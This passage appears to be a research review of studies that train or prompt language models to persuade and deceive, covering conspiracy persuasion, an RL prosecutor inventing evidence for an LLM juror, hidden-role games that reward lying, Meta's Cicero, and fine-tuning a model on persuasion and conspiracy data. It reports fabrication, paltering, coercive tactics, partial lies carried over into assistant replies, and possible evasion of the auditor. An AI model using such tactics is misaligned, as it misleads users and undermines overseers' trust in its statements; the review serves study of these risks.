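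The other test compared all the combinations of model, training and instructions. In the third study, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost no change. In the second study, the figures were 0.49 for accurate claims and 0.14 for inaccurate ones. These are correlations, and models that make more errors may also be less persuasive for other reasons. Still, they don't suggest that people found false claims more convincing than true ones.

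Accuracy can fall even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, because the reward model doesn't check facts and a model that makes more factual claims is likely to get more of them wrong.

### Conspiracy theories and an instruction to be accurate

A model can find true arguments for either side of most policy questions, but fewer for a conspiracy theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The researchers did not train any model on changes of belief, so their results are evidence about what persuades people, not about what training would produce.

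When its instructions allowed it to invent evidence, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. Everyone who heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation correcting the false claims, which brought their average belief slightly below its starting level. In another study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained as good at arguing against conspiracy theories but became about two-thirds less effective at promoting them.

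Part of this fall occurred because GPT-4o did not follow the instruction to promote the theory in 14.8% of these conversations, often because the facts led it to argue the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory and raised belief by about 7.6 points, which is 64% of its effect without the accuracy instruction. The average over both groups is therefore about 4.4 points (0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4).

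The comparison is limited because one version was allowed to fabricate, the other was forbidden to, and there was no version with a neutral instruction. The two studies also recruited participants separately, and those who talked with the truthful version were 11 years younger on average. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

Even so, the two-thirds fall is hard to explain if falsehood never helps. The findings on policy and on conspiracy theories are consistent if false claims help more when less true evidence is available. A model arguing for higher rail subsidies loses little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth, while one arguing that the moon landing was faked soon runs out of true evidence to use. A reward for changing opinions would then encourage fabrication most when the model has a weak case, and testing on a politically balanced set of policy issues would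 understate the problem.

But banning false claims doesn't prevent deception. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the version of GPT-4o that was free to invent evidence still raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points, almost as much as its overall average. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", using true statements to mislead, for instance by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side. The fact-check that Hackenburg and colleagues used would rate such a conversation as accurate, because it judges one claim at a time.

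In their last study, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations where it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
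| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Of the three models that usually complied, Claude had the smallest share of false claims and raised belief in the theory the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that persuasion doesn't require many false claims. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so belief fell.

Participants also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The three compliant models raised belief substantially, but none produced a statistically clear increase in the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory. When the four models argued against the theory, that share fell by 24 percentage points. Training a model on what people are willing to say in public might therefore give it less reward for misleading them than training it on what they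 privately believe.

### What the researchers released

Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code and aggregated data, but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Training a similar reward model would require conversations like these, and collecting 56,283 of them at nine minutes each would take about 8,400 hours of people's time. The researchers' data statement doesn't list the reward model among the released materials either. They trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't let customers download the weights.

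The method is public, including the number of candidate replies. A developer without the conversations could instead fine-tune a model on a public persuasion dataset, although training by imitation brought no significant gain here. Costello and colleagues shared their data more openly, on a website where anyone can browse their conversations, including those in which a version of GPT-4o without safeguards persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

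## Courtroom persuasion trained on a juror's belief

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to change beliefs, which Hackenburg and colleagues had not tried. The model's target was another language model. The researchers chose criminal trials because the fixed list of evidence makes an invented fact easier to identify than in a political discussion.

### How the trials work

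The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings cover 1674 to 1913. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divided the transcripts into separate items of evidence and turned each trial into a game between a prosecutor and a court. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these cases for training and kept 100 for testing.

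In each game the prosecutor makes three arguments. After each one, the juror gives its reasons and a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ is its belief after the third argument, and the format score rewards the model for setting out its reasoning and argument as instructed. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and is told to demand overwhelming proof. If a stubborn juror ends at 0.9, the prosecutor earns 0.8 plus the format score, whether or not the defendant was guilty.

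The main prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion weights. The juror was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which did not change during the 100 steps of training.

The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. They told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold some evidence, but that everything it revealed was true. There was also no defence lawyer. A juror in this position has little reason to doubt an invented exhibit, so fabrication probably worked better here than it would in a real court.

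### More belief and more invented evidence

With a stubborn juror, the average increase in its belief in guilt went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The juror started at 0.1, so its average final belief was about 0.96, which means it must have been nearly certain of guilt in almost every test case, however weak the evidence on record.

The models also made more fabricated claims after training, going from about one per trial with a stubborn juror to more than six. By the end of training, nearly all of these trials contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral juror.

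Wei and colleagues also tracked 11 tactics they call misaligned. Some distort the facts, and others put improper pressure on the juror, for example by misstating the burden of proof. The number of different misaligned tactics per trial rose by more than 25%. False information, misrepresentation of real evidence, and "belief coercion" (dictating what the juror should believe) increased the most.

When a stubborn juror explains its doubts, it may encourage the prosecutor to invent the missing evidence. In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and explained that it had seen neither an eyewitness nor a confession. The 4B prosecutor then produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the evidence list, and the collection of cases ends in 1913, before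 surveillance video existed.

The 8B prosecutor also fabricated evidence when it had little left to gain. In a forgery case, the juror's belief had already reached 0.92 when the prosecutor invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession. These could have added at most 0.08 to its reward.

The same model that played the juror also audited the arguments for misaligned tactics. Doctoral students reviewed its audit verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them. The students could see those verdicts, which may have raised agreement, but a few auditing errors would not explain an increase from one fabrication to six.

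### Fabrication in house sales and nutrition advice

Wei and colleagues then tested the trained prosecutors on two tasks they had not been trained on. In one, a seller who knows the truth about a house's features, such as a garage or a basement, tries to persuade a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt habits that improve energy levels. The 211 versions of the house task were built from only five features, and the 28 versions of the nutrition task from only five facts.

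Both models fabricated substantially more in both settings after courtroom training, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. The researchers don't report whether buyers or patients became easier to persuade, so the models may only have learned a general tendency to add specific, unsupported details.

### Which tactics earned reward

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials with a stubborn juror to find out what the reward favoured. Some prompts to the prosecutor gave no advice on tactics, some allowed only one of 42 named tactics, and others listed all 42 but forbade the 11 misaligned ones.

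A strong case leaves the juror highly convinced whatever the prosecutor does, so a simple comparison of tactics would be misleading. The researchers subtracted the average effects of each case and of each combination of model and prompt. A tactic then got credit only if the juror ended up more convinced than usual for that case, model and prompt.

Belief coercion, misrepresentation and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with higher belief. Some tactics the researchers count as aligned were also associated with higher belief, including logical appeals and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point), but the reward didn't favor them over the others. These correlations treat one tactic at a time, so they can't separate the effect of an invented confession from that of a logical argument built on it.

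The "aligned" category is also broader than honest persuasion. Besides anchoring, it includes time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which the list describes as often unconscious. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation to include exploiting a cognitive bias. A count of the 11 misaligned tactics therefore misses some of the manipulation in these trials, and a penalty based on that count does not apply to it.

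### Whether the model knew its claims were false

To separate deception from hallucination, Wei and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications. They took 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end, and at each stage asked the model whether each claim was a fact about the case.

They asked the model in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence but not the argument it had been making. In the in-role version, they replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabrication, and the judge interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

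Training made the fabrications more blatant, so a model at any given stage recognised later ones more easily. But training also made the models worse at recognising fabrications. When shown the same false claims, a fully trained model accepted more of them than an untrained one. Both models made more mistakes when playing their role than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination. When asked directly, with no argument to defend, the model still accepted some invented claims, which supports this conclusion. The answers it gave as prosecutor are harder to interpret, because a model that calls its own invention true in that role may be continuing to lie.

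Another experiment suggests that the prosecutor's misaligned tactics don't come mainly from a failure to recognise false claims. The researchers trained the prosecutor to identify fabrications while rewarding it for persuasion. They included real evidence with one detail changed, and accurate paraphrases, so that the model couldn't rely on length or style. It became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, yet it used nearly as many misaligned tactics as before. The fabrications it still produced were, by the researchers' definition, closer to deception than hallucination.

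### Attempts to prevent the misconduct

Telling the models which tactics were forbidden helped only a little. Wei and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, a full list of permitted and forbidden tactics reduced misaligned tactics by 6.2% in the 4B model and 13.8% in the 8B model. As training continued, the models went back to using misaligned tactics. In one case, a model playing the prosecutor wrote in its reasoning that it would make "no false claims or misrepresentation", then presented an invented letter dated 1 November 1849.

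Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on 614 trials without misaligned tactics. When the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, misaligned tactics initially fell by 45.1% in the 4B model and 16.4% in the 8B model. Examples from the models themselves reduced them by 19.2% and 27.2%, respectively. Reinforcement learning on belief alone eroded these reductions too, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used somewhat fewer misaligned tactics.

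Penalizing misaligned tactics worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one the auditor found, and trained for 200 steps. The table shows changes over reinforcement learning, with a stubborn juror. In both penalty runs, the researchers also gave the model the full list of tactics.

| Training | Misaligned tactics, 4B | Misaligned tactics, 8B | Rise in belief, 4B | Rise in belief, 8B |
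|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief reward only | over +25% | over +25% | +76% | +132% |
| With penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| With penalty, after GPT-5.4-mini examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalty removed most of the models' gain in persuasiveness, though they were still more persuasive than before training. Training that started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples gave the best compromise, roughly the same as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 achieved in the same trials. A 14B model showed a similar pattern.

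Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove. The design of the penalty may be one reason. It subtracts 0.3 for any use of false information, no matter how many facts the prosecutor invents. And if an invented confession raises the juror's final belief from 0.5 to 0.9, the prosecutor gains 0.4 and still comes out 0.1 ahead after the penalty.

The auditor that set the penalties also measured the improvement, so the models may partly have learned to avoid detection. The review by doctoral students offers some reassurance because it included trials from models trained with the penalty. The penalised models also used fewer misaligned tactics in house sales and nutrition advice, although they had not been trained on those tasks.

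The researchers reran the case of the sailor's clothes with a 4B model trained with GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty. This time, the prosecutor relied on the listed evidence, and the juror's belief reached 0.82 after two arguments. But neither argument mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself. The rules allowed the prosecutor to choose its evidence, and the list of misaligned tactics doesn't include leaving out inconvenient facts.

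### Penalising false beliefs instead of tactics

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the house and nutrition tasks, penalises the false belief itself. Its measure, "belief misalignment", compares the listener's beliefs with the truth before and after the conversation. Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller's hints raise this to 90%, the buyer's belief has moved 0.4 further from the truth, even if the seller said nothing false. The measure adds up these changes across all the features and divides by the number of messages the seller sent.

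Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures, such as counting false statements.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, playing the house seller, to keep this measure low.

| Model | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
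| Base model, before their training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning against deception | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The headline 77.6% reduction in deception compares the last row with the standard instruction-tuned version. Compared with the base model used for training, the reduction is about 74%. The average task reward fell by about a quarter, although the paper reports no significant sacrifice in task performance. Results varied widely between conversations, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered conversations removed less deception but did not measurably reduce task performance.

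Another run trained the model for task reward alone. The model's belief misalignment ended at 0.44, almost unchanged, but its task reward fell to 0.40, so the training hadn't made it better at selling. The run is therefore only weak evidence against the courtroom result, because it doesn't show much about what successful training would do.

Because belief misalignment measures what the listener ends up believing, it could catch a misleading omission that a list of forbidden tactics would miss. But using it requires knowing the truth. That's easy for a house with five features, but the Old Bailey records don't establish whether each defendant was guilty. A court could still apply the measure to smaller facts, such as who carried the bag.

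### Trained persuaders against other models

A persuader might succeed because it has learned the weaknesses of the one model it trained against, and model jurors do have individual weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues found that jurors told to follow Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence) still convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first. Different models also reached different verdicts under identical instructions.

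One remedy is to train against several kinds of juror. Cheng and colleagues simulated them using equations from psychology and economics, including one that raises the strength of the evidence to a power β. Suppose a juror starts at 10% belief in guilt, and the evidence is 20 times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Under Bayes' rule (β = 1), belief rises to 69%. A cautious juror with β = 0.5 ends at 33%, and an impressionable one with β = 1.5 ends at 91%. Prosecutors trained against a mixture of jurors changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against jurors following Bayes' rule. This modest gain held even when the juror was GPT-5-mini, which is evidence that it transfers to a new target.

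In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had earlier trained a small model to change another model's stance on debate topics, and they report that its improvement transferred to other target models. Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off between persuasion and misaligned tactics when they replaced their juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from a different developer.

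*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to persuade a target model, Qwen3-14B, to accept proposals in areas such as healthcare and finance. The target played a person with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure. After each reply, the researchers asked a copy of the target three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was more open to the proposal. They rewarded the persuader when the probability of "yes" rose, and gave it more reward if the target finally agreed.

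With both rewards, the persuader won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations. Without the questions, the highest rate was 35.8%. When the researchers rewarded only the answers to the questions, the rate was 19.2%, because many targets came to view the proposal more favorably but wanted something checked before committing. Rewarding a model for changing beliefs doesn't necessarily make it good at changing decisions.

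Liu and colleagues also tried the persuader on two unfamiliar targets, using 60 scenarios. It won agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, compared with 52% for the original target. Luna may just be more agreeable, and with 60 scenarios the gap between 45% and 52% could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that the trained persuader did better than every untrained model it was compared with, on all three targets.

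The model also seems to have learned something more general than a trick phrase. In about 80% of its opening messages, it asked about the target's concerns, and it later offered concrete plans and asked for a commitment, as a good salesperson might. Liu and colleagues recorded how often it cited evidence, but that count doesn't show whether the evidence was real.

All of these trained persuaders faced language models, so none of the results shows that their tactics work on people. Cheng and You recruited 45 participants, but only to judge whether the target model's changes of belief looked reasonable. Human jurors would be harder to deceive with the courtroom fabrications, because a defence lawyer would challenge the evidence and the jurors would not be instructed to treat it as true. They would surely notice that a surveillance video was out of place in a historical trial, but they might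 well believe a forged letter.

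## Hidden-role games that reward lying

The rules of a hidden-role game determine who has won, so there is no need for a judge like the language model that Wei and colleagues had to ask how guilty the defendant seemed. In the version of Werewolf that He and colleagues used, two werewolves, who know each other, hide among four villagers, who know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill a player. One villager, the Seer, learns whether a chosen player is a werewolf, and another, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player during the game. Each day the survivors speak in turn and vote to execute someone. The villagers win when both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers.

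A program can run thousands of these games and score each one correctly, and a model can't raise its score by writing text that an AI judge happens to rate highly. The same reward trains models to conceal their role when they play werewolves and to detect werewolves when they play villagers.

### Cicero, which played against people

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an early system of this kind that played the board game Diplomacy against real people. Diplomacy has no hidden roles, but players can hide their plans. Seven players compete for territory, negotiating in private and then all moving at once, and they don't have to keep their promises.

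*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two main parts. A dialogue model with 2.7 billion weights learned to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. A separate planner, which chose the moves, was trained by reinforcement learning in games against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. These practice games contained no messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. The dialogue model therefore never received a direct reward for a message that fooled someone and helped win a game.

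The designers wanted Cicero to be honest about its moves. The planner sent Cicero's currently intended moves to the dialogue model, which generated a message to match. To train the dialogue model to do this, the researchers used another model to label each human message with the moves it implied. They trained that labelling model only on exchanges that a lie detector had classified as truthful. A filter then blocked messages that contradicted the plan, though it caught only 65% of them in a test. Another filter blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's position, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim. Cicero was therefore built to withhold information, although Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful".

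Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta did not tell them that they were facing an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that earlier versions had deceived more and played worse. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because a Diplomacy player needs allies, and people stop cooperating with someone they don't trust.

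### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and disagreed with Meta's description of Cicero. Their 2023 survey shares the title *AI Deception* with the later paper by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and once England believed this, it told Germany they could attack. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, then told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The survey presents such cases as a warning about AI outside games.

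Mike Lewis, a member of Meta's team, had said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally but sometimes changed its mind. Cicero recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so its promise to England could have matched its plan at the time. The essay *we need to talk about cicero* grants that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. A promise is little use to an ally if the plan behind it can change with the next message. The functional definition of deception does not depend on what Cicero intended. England relied on the promise and Cicero stood to gain, so the North Sea case looks deceptive under that definition. The girlfriend story is simpler because it had nothing to do with moves, and the planner gave the dialogue model no facts to check it against.

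A few transcripts can't show how often this happened. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games with people who knew that an AI was playing. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers compared the moves that players promised with the moves they made:

| Measure | Cicero, to people | People, to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken promise | 0.76% | 1.5% |
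| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke promises less often than people did, but people suspected it more. The counts of broken promises are uncertain because about half of the cases the software flagged were false alarms, and it could not detect false offers of alliance.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which only some copies could communicate. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero sometimes deceived people, but it seems to have won mainly through better tactics.

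### Six games with a win or a loss as the reward

He and colleagues trained the model that does the talking, so in their experiment winning changed what it said as well as how it voted. They trained it on three games and tested it on three others.

| Game | Use | Hidden side | How the hidden side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves | They equal or outnumber the villagers |
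| Undercover | Training | Two players with a different secret word | One of them is among the last two players |
| Insider | Training | One player who knows the word the others must guess | The group guesses the word but fails to identify the Insider |
| Spyfall | Test | One spy who doesn't know the secret location | The spy is among the last two players |
| Resistance | Test | Two spies on a team that carries out missions | Three missions fail, or the group rejects five proposed teams in a row |
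| Chameleon | Test | One player who doesn't know the secret word | The group accuses someone else, or the Chameleon names the word |

Qwen3 models of three sizes first learned to imitate the winning side's turns in 292 games played by stronger models. Each model then played one member of a team during reinforcement learning. Unchanging copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Google's Gemma-3-27B played the other team. In the tests, each model played a whole team, and the table shows its win rates against Gemma.

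| Model | Games | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Training | 29.2% | 48.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Test | 19.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Test | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Training | 42.2% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Test | 45.8% | 48.3% | 55.6% |

Even with a strategy guide that GPT-5 wrote for each game, the untrained 4B model did much worse than the trained one. It won 41.7% of the training games and 42.8% of the test games.

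Every repeat of the experiment produced gains on the training games. The rise from 40% to 54% on the test games is less certain. He and colleagues report the main run's results after 180 rounds of updates, when it did best on those games. A second run with the same settings scored 38.1% after 180 rounds, slightly below the imitation-trained model. Ten further runs with half as many games per round ended at 45.8% on average, so a typical gain may be closer to 6 points than to 15.

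### The hidden side's gains did not carry over

The results are different when the two sides are considered separately. Each figure below covers 360 matches with the 4B model across all six games. Qwen3.8-27B was not used in training.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
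| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the majority's win rate by 16 or 17 percentage points against both Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B. It raised the hidden side's win rate by 22.5 points against Gemma but did not raise it against Qwen3.8-27B. With 360 games, a true gain of about 7 points could be missed by chance, but a gain of 22 points could not.

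The comparison favours the majority in one respect, because the model played a whole team in the tests and its villagers only had to convince copies of themselves. In Werewolves, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 before reinforcement learning, and they won 36 of those 37. In one game, three villagers repeated the Seer's accusations word for word. One of them, Shirley, even repeated a complaint about people targeting Shirley. This kind of coordination works no matter who plays the werewolves. The hidden side doesn't get the same advantage, because the players it has to fool are all on the other team.

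### From false claims to false accusations

To see how the model's lies changed, He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, label every public speech by the trained team. They kept a label only if it came with an exact quote from the speech. The table gives the share of the hidden side's speeches that contained each kind of lie.

| Kind of lie | Untrained | After imitation | 180 rounds | 240 rounds |
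|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Stating a fact it knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| White lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

A werewolf who claims to be the Seer risks being contradicted by the real Seer, so a vague accusation is safer. When a spy in Resistance said of a loyal player that "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious", nothing in the record could prove the spy wrong. The reward depended only on winning, and training evidently favored lies that nobody could check. However, the second row leaves out Undercover, where hidden players described the other side's word as their own in half of their speeches after 180 rounds.

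Claiming a false role can still work. Jiang, Shi and colleagues, in *One Model, All Roles* (2026), trained a 4B model that played every seat in Werewolf, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. About 59% of the werewolves that survived to the end had claimed a plausible villager role, compared with 35% of those eliminated earlier. Part of this difference may be because werewolves that live longer have more chances to claim one.

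The shift away from outright lies also appeared outside the games. He and colleagues tested the 4B model on 290 AI-LieDar conversations, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known product fault. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, played the user and judged the replies.

| Training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
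| Imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, 180 rounds | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's outright falsehoods fell by a third, but the share of truthful replies did not rise. It fell slightly, from 26.2% to 23.9%, which could be chance. The model deceived the user about as often as before, but more often through partial lies, which conceal the problem or talk around it and are harder to catch. Counting only outright falsehoods would therefore make the model seem more honest than before. A habit that the games rewarded had transferred to ordinary assistance. The test doesn't measure whether a real user would have believed the evasions.

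### What longer training did

Between 180 and 240 rounds, the 4B model's win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% on the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on the test games. Most of the drop came from the hidden roles. Spies in Resistance went from winning 52 of 60 games to winning 27, partly because they sabotaged missions less reliably, playing the mission-failing card 60% of the time instead of 98%.

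An accused Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word, and the model's success at this dropped from 92% to 37%. After 180 rounds, the model correctly guessed "rabbit" in one game. After 240 rounds, given the same starting position, it said it needed to eat some cheese and guessed "moo", its own clue.

Some of the hidden side's success came from skills other than deception. Playing the right card and working out a secret word both help a hidden player win without misleading anyone in conversation. A rising win rate for the hidden side is therefore only an indirect measure of how well a model lies.

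### When winning teaches too little

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had much less success with a win-or-loss reward. They trained a model in one seat of six games, with unchanging language models in the other seats. In Werewolf, the average reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) peaked at 0.88 but ended around 0.38. In Avalon, a relative of Resistance, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In Spyfall, it stayed fairly flat. Results were reasonably steady only in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave a public record.

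Their explanation is that a single result gives little information about which of many speeches and votes mattered. He and colleagues faced the same problem, but their model had first imitated winning players, and each update drew on 288 games. Either difference could explain why their model improved more steadily.

The Assassin role in Avalon supports this explanation. The Assassin's side can still win at the end of the game if the Assassin correctly names the player who is Merlin. When the model always played the Assassin, it improved steadily on the win-or-loss reward alone, because so much depended on that one guess. It learned to give short, agreeable answers until it had to guess. Although the Assassin belongs to the hidden side, the model mostly learned to read other players.

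Zhang and colleagues also trained models directly on deception. In One Night Werewolf, the model played the Minion, who knows the werewolf and tries to protect it. The Minion chose an innocent player, and its reward rose when others voted for that player and not for the werewolf. All five models improved at steering votes, by amounts ranging from 2.1% for Qwen3-4B to 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B. Rewarding the wrong vote gives a model more information than rewarding the final result, so a developer who wanted a better liar would have reason to do it.

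They tested only the good side against new opponents. Their trained villagers, rewarded for identifying werewolves and for leading votes against them, won between 72% and 96% of games against nine different models. This agrees with the majority's results in He and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't show whether skill at lying also transfers to new opponents.

### A limit on deception, or too few opponents

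He and colleagues suggest that learned deception adapts to the opponent it was trained against. This is plausible because a werewolf has to exploit what a particular villager overlooks, whereas villagers can compare what people say with how they vote and who dies, which is useful against any werewolf.

The model's habit of copying may be an example. After 120 rounds, 45% of the hidden side's speeches nearly repeated something an opponent had said. In one game of Chameleon, four players gave the clues "wool", "fiber", "soft" and "south". The Chameleon repeated "wool", then repeated another player's accusation against the person who had said "south", and everyone voted for that innocent player. Gemma's players did not object to the copying, but a more attentive opponent might.

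He and colleagues also suggest that one training opponent may have been too few. Their results partly support this. Imitating examples from games against nine different models had raised the hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8-27B from 26.7% to 37.5%, but it also made the model's speech more coherent, which would help against any opponent. In a separate run, the model trained only against itself, and after 40 rounds it won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, which it had never faced. That figure combines both sides, and the run later failed when the model began producing endless text.

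Two earlier projects used more varied training and tested their systems in games with people. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), Xu, Yu and colleagues had a language model propose several speeches or votes and trained a small separate network to choose among them. They trained the network against a population of different agents. In games with people, the system won about as often as an average human player. The training left the language model itself unchanged, so the method resembles best-of-n selection more than the training He and colleagues used.

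In *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on responses from games among several agents. When playing a werewolf, the model hid its role better than a version trained only by imitation. Human players asked to judge whether each other player was a person or an AI were right about this model 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. Passing as a person is different from passing as a villager, but both require the model to mislead people it did not train on.

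Skill at hidden roles probably isn't always tied to one opponent, given these results. The persuader that Liu and colleagues trained against a single model also did well against two others, apparently because asking about someone's concerns works on many listeners. Tactics like that can transfer even from narrow training. The flat 37.5% suggests that He and colleagues' hidden side mostly learned tactics that rely on one model's inattention, which can't transfer. A direct test would train one copy of a model against a single opponent and another against many, then compare their win rates as the hidden side against models and people that neither copy had played against.

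## Models fine-tuned on published persuasion and deception data

Training a model on games or on people's changes of opinion takes tens of thousands of games or conversations. An outsider with less money could instead download a small open model and fine-tune it on published data. Restricting deception data can't take away what outsiders can already do with existing models and datasets.

### Training on Anthropic's persuasion dataset

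In 2024 Anthropic published the data from a study of how persuasive its models were. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument by a person or a model, and rated the claim again. According to Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), the study covered 28 topics and had 3,832 participants, and the arguments were around 250 words long. Anthropic allowed the model to make things up in some of the arguments.

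Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used this dataset to train Llama 3.1 8B. They started from a public version that refuses fewer requests than the original, and trained it in three stages, keeping a copy after each:

1. **Conspiracy pages.** The model learned by supervised fine-tuning to write the text of conspiracy web pages, given their titles.
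2. **Persuasive arguments.** It learned to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's dataset, whether or not they had changed anyone's mind.
3. **Preferences.** The researchers paired arguments for the same claim whose ratings had changed by clearly different amounts (a gap of more than 2 points). They trained the model to favour the one that had moved its reader further.

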